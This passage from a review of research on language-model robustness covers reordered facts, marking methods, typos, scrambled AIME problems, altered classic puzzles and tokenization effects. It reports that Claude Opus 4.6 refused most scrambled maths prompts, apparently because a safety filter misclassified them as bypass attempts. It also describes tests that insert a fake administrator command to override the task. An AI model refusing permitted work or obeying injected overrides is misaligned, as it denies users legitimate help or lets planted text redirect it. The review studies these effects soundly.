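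Putting a problem's facts in a better order can also raise scores. *The Curse of Verbalization* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on maths problems that don't present the facts in the order the solution uses them. GPT-4o rewrote each problem twice, once with the facts in the solution's order and once in reverse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all did better with the solution's order, measured by whether most of several sampled answers were right. The reverse order lowered scores by less than the solution's order raised them, and in two settings scores were slightly higher than with the original problem. For DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested, the differences on this measure were marginal.

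The gain doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness, because the rewritten problem contains a hint that would probably help a student too. The rewriting model received the facts in the order the solution uses them, so its version shows what to do first.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that models tend to discuss facts in the order they read them. They tested this with 300 problems that used nonsense words like "plumbus" and "fleeb" and had no correct solution. Across twelve models, those that followed the order of the nonsense words less closely ranked higher on a public leaderboard for maths and coding, with a correlation of 0.87. But stronger models differ from weaker ones in many other ways, so this doesn't show that flexible ordering makes them stronger.

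### Whether the marking is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how testers mark the answers. A program that looks for an exact phrase will reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and a new prompt format may change the model's phrasing without changing its answer. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and compared rigid marking with marking by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

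On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under the rigid method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under that method and 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper reports a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with that standard deviation and should probably be 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable with the judge. The average correlation between rankings from pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changed.

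Sclar's results partly support the argument. When her team scored a model by whether its output began with the expected answer, 24% of single small edits moved accuracy by at least five points. When they compared the probabilities of the valid answers instead, 11% did. The scoring method therefore accounted for a good part of the sensitivity, but not all of it.

However, the Gemma result doesn't isolate the effect of marking, because the way the model answered also changed. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read an answer that the model had written. NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about long stories, is a better test because the models wrote their answers under both methods. On this benchmark, the ranking correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.87 with the judge. On competition maths, the correlation stayed at about 0.96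 because the rigid marker could already recognise equivalent expressions, so a judge was unnecessary.

Many individual answers also changed even though the average was stable. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge and 73% over all six benchmarks. Hua and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but it may not seem high to a user who asks a question in only one wording. Their seven models were also either small or released no later than early 2025, and the templates changed only the instructions and the answer format.

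Lenient marking can't explain the results on premise order either, since Chen's team checked whether each proof was valid.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta first released in March 2026, changes the question itself. The table gives its worst-case drop in percentage points for each of four groups of perturbations, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

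| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Characters added at both ends | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 was the exception on paraphrasing, losing more than five points. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. Adding five spaces at each end raised Claude's score by 1.5 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

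By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, and few people make that many. To check that the questions could still be answered, the researchers used a GPT-5 judge, which found a problem in only 5 of 2,400 cases. But the judge was given the original beside the damaged version, which makes the damaged one much easier to read, while the models being tested were given only the damaged version.

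On a coding benchmark, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the damaged text into its program, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. The program's logic was intact, so the model failed because it didn't repair the text.

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between versions of a question

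Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten versions and another in five of the ten. Its accuracy is 75%, and the total variance of its scores is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two questions' average scores, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625. The variance between versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance.

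By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. A model can have a high share and still rarely be wrong. If it got every question right in 95% of versions, all questions would be equally hard, and the measure would attribute 100% of the variance to wording. With one run per version, the share also includes the model's random variation.

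#### When a chain of thought protects accuracy

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces, both with and without a chain of thought.

| | Clean questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chain of thought | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.8 |
| With a chain of thought | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.4 |

The smaller drop with chain of thought is statistically significant, but the perturbations increased the number of wrong answers by nearly the same proportion, about a third, with and without it. Chain of thought therefore made Claude more accurate but not proportionally more robust.

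*Brittlebench* suggests that reasoning helps only when the perturbation hasn't also damaged the reasoning. GPT-5 rated the quality of each chain of thought, and gave slightly lower ratings when the question had been altered and higher ones when the final answer was right. But GPT-5 had the correct answer while rating, so it may have given some reasoning a lower rating just because it led to a wrong answer.

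Reasoning protected models much better in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiments. One difference is that gibberish leaves the question intact, so a model that finds the question can work from the original wording. If a typo makes the model misread a word, a longer chain of thought may build on the mistake.

### A ladder of severity

Testing at a single level of noise shows whether a model fails at that level, but not how much noise it can tolerate. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at five levels, to the 100 GSM8K questions that GSM-Symbolic is based on. For most kinds, the level depends on how much of the character sequence changed. A program measured this after each question was generated, because a model asked for a heavy paraphrase may produce a light one. After automatic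 checks on meaning, 4,473 of the 5,673 questions remained.

Golsefid counts a model as collapsed at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unchanged questions. The table gives that level, or a dash if the model never collapsed.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typos and corrupted text | – | – | – | 2 |
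| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Longer context | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Question made unanswerable | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The two stronger models, both from 2025, never collapsed on the first five kinds of change. The 80% threshold is lenient, since o4-mini could have fallen from 98% to 79% without crossing it. But its accuracy barely dropped, staying between 96.5% and 99% on those five kinds when larger changes were given more weight.

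The performance of all four models collapsed on the last two kinds of perturbation, unanswerable questions and conflicting instructions, but neither is a surface change. An unanswerable question has no numerical answer, and its five levels are different types of impossibility, not degrees of severity. Conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a command, supposedly from an administrator, to override the task. A model that obeys one may have understood the arithmetic but misjudged which instruction to follow.

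The results for typos look very different from those in *Brittlebench*, where GPT-5 lost nine points. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, whereas o4-mini is a reasoning model, and school arithmetic questions are easier to reconstruct from text with typos than many exam questions. Golsefid also used a language model to filter out questions whose meaning had changed, which may have removed some of the hardest to read.

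### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 text transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. A short program can reverse each transformation. The table shows one transformation from each group, applied to the words "Maria has 3 pencils".

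| Group | Transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Double negatives; words swapped for opposites; words in meaningless wrappers | Maria has not not 3 pencils |
| Interleaving | A second problem mixed in by line, word or character | Maria A has train 3 leaves pencils at |
| Reversal | Order of sentences, order of words, or letters within each word | airaM sah 3 slicnep |
| Grids | Text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or snaking along rows or columns | "Maria has" above "slicnep 3" |

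Except for the double negatives, which need no explanation, the prompt described the transformation in plain English. For the encoded problems, it told the model to recover the original text first and then solve it. Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, sampling 8 answers per problem from commercial models and 16 from open ones. The average drops in accuracy, where they state them, were:

| Model | Average drop |
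|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

All the models handled substitutions fairly well. The open models did much worse on reversals and grids, and some scored zero when a transformation split words into separate characters, possibly because of how models divide text into tokens.

Claude's drop has a different explanation. Golikov and colleagues report that it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules, but they didn't test this. Their chart also combines refusals with wrong answers. A refusal is still a failure for someone who wants the problem solved, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have solved it.

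The low scores of the open models are also hard to interpret, because a model must decode the text before it can solve the problem. A model that solves 95% of clean problems but decodes only 70% of the grids correctly will score about 66%, even if its mathematics is unaffected. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked along rows and 65% when it snaked down columns. The two versions are identical once decoded, so the difference must come from the decoding or its side effects.

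One side effect is longer answers. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and got none right. Any answer cut off at the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong, and with an average that high, many of its attempts were probably cut off.

Golikov and colleagues argue that the transformations are trivial for a person with pen and paper. But if a person miscopied a letter from a grid and then solved the wrong problem, we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't do the mathematics. Testing the models separately on decoding the text would have shown how much decoding and mathematical skill each contributed to the results.

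They ran one experiment without any decoding, in which they gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model became less accurate on that problem as more problems came before it. This suggests that a model's own earlier working can interfere with later reasoning, so a long decoding step might also harm the mathematical reasoning that follows it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy on scrambled problems came from this interference.

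### Logic problems with no decoding step

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, designed a cleaner test. Their problems are lists of conditions with at most two parts, joined by "or", and the model has to say whether all of them can be true together. Computer scientists call this 2-SAT. For example:

- Ann is absent, or Bob attends.
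- Bob is absent, or Ann is absent.
- Ann attends, or Cal attends.
- Cal is absent, or Ann attends.

If Ann attends, the first condition requires Bob to attend, and the second then requires Ann to be absent. If Ann is absent, the third requires Cal to attend, and the fourth then requires Ann to attend. Both cases end in a contradiction, so the conditions cannot all be met. A list of this type is impossible to satisfy exactly when some statement implies its opposite and that opposite implies the statement.

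A program can therefore generate new problems and change their order or wording while keeping the answer correct. It can also raise the difficulty separately by making the chains longer. According to the slides for the study *Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?* (2026), a computer solves such problems quickly, so a model's failures can't be blamed on the amount of searching required.

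The main results come from seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tests of order and wording used four of these models. Results were similar across six fixed wordings, whether the conditions concerned party guests, teams or locked doors. Each setting used only ten sets of conditions, so this test would miss small differences.

The order of the conditions affected accuracy in every type of problem, but not always in the way Chen's results would suggest. Shuffling the conditions improved accuracy in problems built from pairs of equivalent statements. Es-sebbani and colleagues think that placing related conditions together can suggest a misleading pattern, which shuffling breaks up. Adding irrelevant conditions about new people or objects lowered accuracy in three of the four types.

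Difficulty had a larger effect than the choice among fixed wordings. When a list of conditions had no solution, GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly 92% of the time with 5 conditions and 40% with 100. On one type of solvable problem with 50 conditions, the same model always answered correctly that a solution existed, but only 8% of the solutions it gave satisfied every condition.

Rewording lowered accuracy most, by about 25 points, when a language model rewrote each condition as a short paragraph in a spy, heist or detective story. The stories are longer and less direct, so finding the conditions becomes part of the task. Some stories may also have changed the problem. In a second check, a language model had to recover each original condition from its paragraph. 95.4% of the paragraphs passed at the first attempt, and the rest were rewritten or replaced with a fixed sentence. But if the check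 missed errors in even 1% of the conditions, about 40% of the problems with 50 conditions would contain at least one error.

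## Altered puzzles that call for a different answer

Most of the edits described so far should leave the answer unchanged, but a tester can also make a small edit that changes the correct answer. Suppose Maria has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 5 pencils, which leaves her with 7. If the question is edited so that she gives away all but 5, the correct answer becomes 5. A model that still calculates 3 × 4 − 5 and answers 7 has failed to change its answer when it should have. Testers usually make such edits to famous puzzles, where a model that recalls the usual answer will be wrong.

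### A Monty Hall puzzle with the opposite answer

In the classic Monty Hall puzzle, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three, because the first choice was right only one time in three.

In the version Avena and colleagues gave to models in 2026, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden sheep". The contestant wants the golden sheep, because a billionaire would pay a great deal to get it back. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. He opens a random one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and it reveals the ordinary sheep.

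| Behind the chosen door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then reveals the ordinary sheep | Product | Chance after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the contestant has chosen the golden sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one, but if she has chosen the car, he can reveal either sheep. The last column shows each product divided by their sum, 1/2. Staying therefore wins the golden sheep two times out of three, and switching one time out of three.

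Several models answered "switch", which looks more like the remembered solution to the original puzzle than a miscalculation. The new version needs a harder calculation, so some models may have got it wrong, but someone who sees two closed doors and misjudges the host's clue would more naturally answer "equivalent", which was also an option.

### Stories about what someone believes

An early example of the reverse test concerned theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard theory-of-mind tests. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam no longer had a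 good reason to believe the label, then measured how GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None (Kosinski's original) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

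Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones, so its score of 99% would be misleading.

That argument works only if the models fail because they lack the skill being tested. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories step by step and found that models often missed a simpler inference, that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. Missing implications explain errors on the transparent-bag story better than errors on the story about the friend, which already says that Sam believes her.

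A typing slip by Ullman also affected GPT-3.5's answers. With the transparent bag, the model usually completed a second sentence, about what Sam loves eating, with "popcorn", but a double space typed by mistake earlier in the story made "chocolate" more likely. The extra space was irrelevant to the puzzle, unlike the bag's transparency, which the model had failed to take into account.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

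In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them very easy. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

In the original puzzle, the chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two counts changes by 0 or 3. If all the chameleons matched, two of the counts would be zero, so their difference would be 0. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and changes of 3 can't bring any of them to 0. The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which matches the number of yellow ones. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and they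 all turn maroon.

A lower score on the edited puzzles could have causes other than memory. As a control, the researchers rewrote 64 of them in new settings with the same logic, for example by changing the chameleons to football fans who switch teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those 64.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
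| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. The reasoning is the same in both trivial versions, so the gain is good evidence that resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the errors. It probably didn't cause all of them, since o1 lost 27 points on the trivial versions and regained only 9 in the new setting. For o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of early 2025, the gain amounts to about three questions.

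Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. o3 solved 60% of the altered versions and GPT-4o solved 30%. Some of the versions are odd riddles. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet, and the solver must say whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog is more likely to be bald.

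### The typing-error objection

A solver who knows a famous puzzle may reasonably take a small change in it for a mistake. Given a school worksheet problem about when two cars driving away from each other will meet, most adults would suspect a misprint, and many would answer the question the teacher probably meant to ask.

That example comes from RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Recitation over Reasoning*. It contains 158 pairs of text problems, mostly at primary-school level. In the original of this pair, the cars start 300 km apart and approach each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the altered version they never meet. (The English translation says the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which could also describe cars approaching each other. The Chinese wording is clearer.)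 The annotators had to change the solution method, not just the numbers, while changing as few words as possible.

To test the objection, Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment but began the prompt by telling the model that the problem was correct and should be taken literally.

| Model | Original | Original, with assurance | Altered | Altered, with assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
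| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o3-mini | 86.0% | 87.1% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 79.0% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 31.9% |

Altering the problems lowered scores by an average of 52 points across all the models, and the assurance recovered only about 5 of those points. The models' assumption that the problems contained misprints therefore seems to explain a small part of the drop, though a larger part for o1 and GPT-4.5. The assurance also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems by 37 points, and the researchers found that models often became too literal. For instance, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of "fairness" and gave no clear answer.

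The control is flawed for the 32 altered problems that have no solution, because telling a model that a problem is correct may suggest that it can be solved. Even so, o1's score on these problems rose from 14% to 27% with this assurance, and to 41% when the prompt also included a different unsolvable problem as an example. R1 reached only 11% with both. Many of the failures on these problems probably come from treating every question as answerable rather than from recalling a particular puzzle.

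The 52-point drop also overstates the effect of familiarity. The researchers chose originals that leading models could already solve, and they did not control for the altered problems' own difficulty, as Malek and colleagues did with their new settings.

### Riddles without a trick

The largest gap on 2026 models comes from *The Riddle Riddle* by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), who took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Sunday" can simply mean the day. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each version ten times, and 100 adults answered a few riddles each.

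| | Genuine riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Memorization affected the results. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

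Fascendini and colleagues considered the objection that looking for a trick is sensible because riddle-like questions nearly always contain one. They replied that, even so, the models don't check whether the content requires a trick. This overstates their own results, in which the models used an inventive reading on 83% of the genuine riddles and 50% of the altered ones. The content did affect the models' answers, though not enough.

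The comparison with people is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the people had no remembered answer to mislead them. Few participants reported knowing the riddles, and the researchers excluded the answers of those who did. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might well say "the horse is called Sunday" too.

All nine models ran with extended reasoning off and could give only a one-sentence explanation. It is hard to predict from earlier work whether more reasoning would have helped. On the altered problems in RoR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with reasoning mode on and 27% with it off. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that override unusual conditions in a problem and return to a familiar method. But in Malek and colleagues' results, the best reasoning models had the smallest drops.

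One altered puzzle in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, offers limited evidence about how newer models perform at their highest reasoning settings. A 60 kg traveller has to cross a river with a wolf and a goat (10 kg each) and a cabbage and a dove (1 kg each). As usual, the goat can't stay alone with the wolf or the cabbage. The raft can carry 70 kg, but holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift.

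The classic puzzle takes seven crossings because the traveller can carry only one thing at a time. In this version, the traveller can take the wolf, the cabbage and the dove together, since 60 + 10 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 67 kg, while the goat waits alone. The traveller then returns with the dove and fetches the goat, making three crossings in total. Four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.80 out of 1 on this puzzle. The marking gives partial credit, so we can't tell from the score how many answered seven, but most of the credit evidently went to sound solutions.

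### Edits to programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, compared harmless and important edits in the same experiment. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and applied up to ten successive edits to each. One series deleted text, another replaced ordinary nouns with obscure technical terms, and the third reversed important words, such as changing "max" to "min". Six models from 2025 wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran these on the tests for the original problems, so a program that passed was still solving the original problem.

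| Edit | Should the program change? | Still passed, with the function's name kept | Still passed, with the name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | No | 85% | 65% |
| Ordinary noun replaced with jargon | Unclear | 56% | 46% |
| Important word reversed | Yes | 46% | 34% |

Ideally, the first row would be near 100% and the last near 0%. The models distinguished between the two kinds of edit, but nearly half of the programs did not reflect a reversed word. Hiding the function's name made the models more responsive to the reversal but worse at handling missing text.

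The effect of the name is relevant to the typing-error objection. If a function is named something like "maxProfit" but the edited text calls for the minimum, the two conflict, and a programmer might reasonably trust the name. The last column is therefore the fairer test of whether a model reads the text.

Even there, the figures are rough. A program that fails the original tests may solve the new problem or may just be broken, and 8% to 15% of programs failed before any edit. Some reversed words may not have changed the required output either. The deletions are also hard to interpret because Ismailov and Asanova describe the last step as a loss of 90% of the text, but they also state that each step removes a tenth of what remains, which would leave 35% after ten steps. Their finding that reasoning versions of the models adapt less rests on a 4-point difference for jargon, where the right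 response is unclear. The difference for reversed words was not significant.

### Scoring stability and responsiveness together

CheckList paired its invariance tests with directional ones because a system that ignores every edit would pass the invariance tests. A model should likewise keep its answer when an edit is irrelevant and change it when the edit is relevant. A benchmark can measure both by giving each question in three versions: the original, one with an irrelevant edit and one with a relevant edit.

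- Stability is the share of correctly answered originals that the model also gets right after the irrelevant edit.
- Responsiveness is the share of correctly answered originals that it also gets right after the relevant edit.
- The joint score is the share of all questions that it gets right in all three versions.

The answers to the pencil question would be 7 for Maria, 7 for Tomasz, and 5 when Maria gives away all but 5. The table compares two imaginary systems.

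| System | Stability | Responsiveness | Average accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the original's correct answer | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Has an independent 90% chance on each version | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

The first system's average accuracy looks respectable, but its joint score is zero. Like any worst-case measure, the joint score is also lowered by ordinary slips, so a benchmark should report all three figures. It should also count how many wrong answers to the relevant edit match the original puzzle's answer. Matching answers suggest that the model recalled the original or assumed the edit was a misprint, while other wrong answers suggest that the new question is harder.

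The irrelevant edit should be about as large as the relevant one. Otherwise, a model might seem responsive just because the relevant edit changed more text. For their baseline, Yang and colleagues similarly have a language model paraphrase a prompt while changing roughly the same fraction of its tokens as the edit under study.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits an image. It reports how much the score changes when the caption is paraphrased and how often the true caption scores higher than one with a wrong object, colour or number.

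Work on agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, has so far been less balanced. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) found that paraphrases and synonyms changed agents' final answers about 20 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or distractors did. They call the first group "meaning-bearing", but all five edits are supposed to keep the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure whether agents change their answers when they should. The gap may partly reflect faulty paraphrases, because a very small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, wrote them and a slightly larger one checked them, while the other three edits followed fixed rules that kept every number in place.

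## Why surface changes alter answers

A swapped name, a typo and an extra sentence can lead to wrong answers for different reasons. Researchers have mainly examined how common a text is in the training data, how it breaks into tokens, and which words the prompt already contains. Each of these factors explains the effects of some changes well and of others hardly at all.

### Common and uncommon text

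A language model is first trained to predict the next token in internet text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training still affects the model on other tasks, such as arithmetic. The paper predicts higher accuracy when the task, the correct answer or the question is of a kind common in that text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer.

Their argument about the answer uses Bayes' rule:

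P(output given input) ∝ P(input given output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second is how common that answer is as a piece of text. If only one answer is possible, the first factor should be zero for all the others, so the second makes no difference. But a trained network rarely outputs exactly zero. If the fit is 0.95 for the correct answer and 0.02 for a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common, the wrong answer scores higher, by 2 to 0.95. Label priors affect multiple-choice answers in the same way.

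To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Some were ordinary sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others had unlikely words in a scrambled order, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones, although the procedure is the same for both. In one sentence with unlikely words, it decoded "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users".

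Training a model to reason weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, and the model's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar tendency in DeepSeek-R1 on another cipher. The model decoded a meaningless text correctly but kept questioning the result because it "does not make sense in English".

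The theory fits the altered puzzles well, since the famous answer is common text and the correct one isn't. It fits a name swap less well, because the pencil answer is 7 for both Maria and Tomasz and only the probability of the question changes. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, the question's probability had much less influence than the answer's. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in rot-13 instead of decoding them, it got 21% of the ordinary sentences right and 11% of the scrambled ones. In three other tasks, including reversing the order of words, the probability of the input made no significant difference. A name could still have an indirect effect, because a chain of thought repeats the names and numbers in the question, but these experiments don't test that.

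How common a question is matters most when the model has to answer from memory. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. Changing a name or number in a benchmark question the model has memorised has a similar effect, because the new question matches the memorised one less closely.

In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frequency of a question's words affects how well models answer it. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase GSM8K questions in more common and rarer words, and kept 738 pairs that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. Llama 3.3 70B solved 88.8% of the common-word versions and 80.5% of the rare-word versions. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% and 63.6%, respectively.

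These scores are oddly low for DeepSeek-V3, since the much smaller Llama 3 8B solved about 75% of the new questions in GSM-Symbolic. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rare-word version of a question, it solved the common-word version too. DeepSeek-V3 therefore solved 59 questions only in the common-word version and none only in the rare-word version. This is surprising, because even repeating an identical prompt usually flips a few answers each way. Common words plausibly help, but the size of the effect needs checking.

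Rare words also reduce accuracy more for some sentence types than for others. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as the vocabulary gets rarer. With the rarest words, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 91.4% to 76.2% for one type of passive sentence, but only from 96.3% to 94.2% for one type of interrogative sentence. If rare words simply stopped models from applying grammatical rules, we'd expect more even losses.

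### How the text breaks into tokens

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens. Tokenizers usually keep common strings whole and split rare ones. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that one tokenizer may treat "dogs" as a single token and another may split it into "dog" and "s". The typo "teh" is more likely to have its own token if the tokenizer's builders used unedited web text. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7, while Mistral's models receive each digit as a separate token, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026). A small change in spelling or number format can therefore give the model quite different tokens.

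A typo changes both the text and its tokens, so it can't show which change caused an error. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated the two by keeping the text the same and splitting it into tokens in unusual ways. For instance, "cat" could be split into "c" and "at". The table shows the effect on GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | Usual tokens | Random splits | Single characters |
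|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.3% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 50.8% | 38.1% |

When the text was split into tokens at random, Qwen kept an average of 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, and OLMo kept 73.1%. Tokenization matters, but these splits ran through the whole question, while a typo affects only a token or two. For a model like Qwen, the change in tokens alone probably can't explain a large drop in performance after a small edit.

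Long sums are an exception. Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer also groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which match the billions, millions, thousands and units. This change raised the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training. Commas can have a similar effect. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did as well or better when numbers had correctly placed commas. The paper treats tokenization as one important factor among several.

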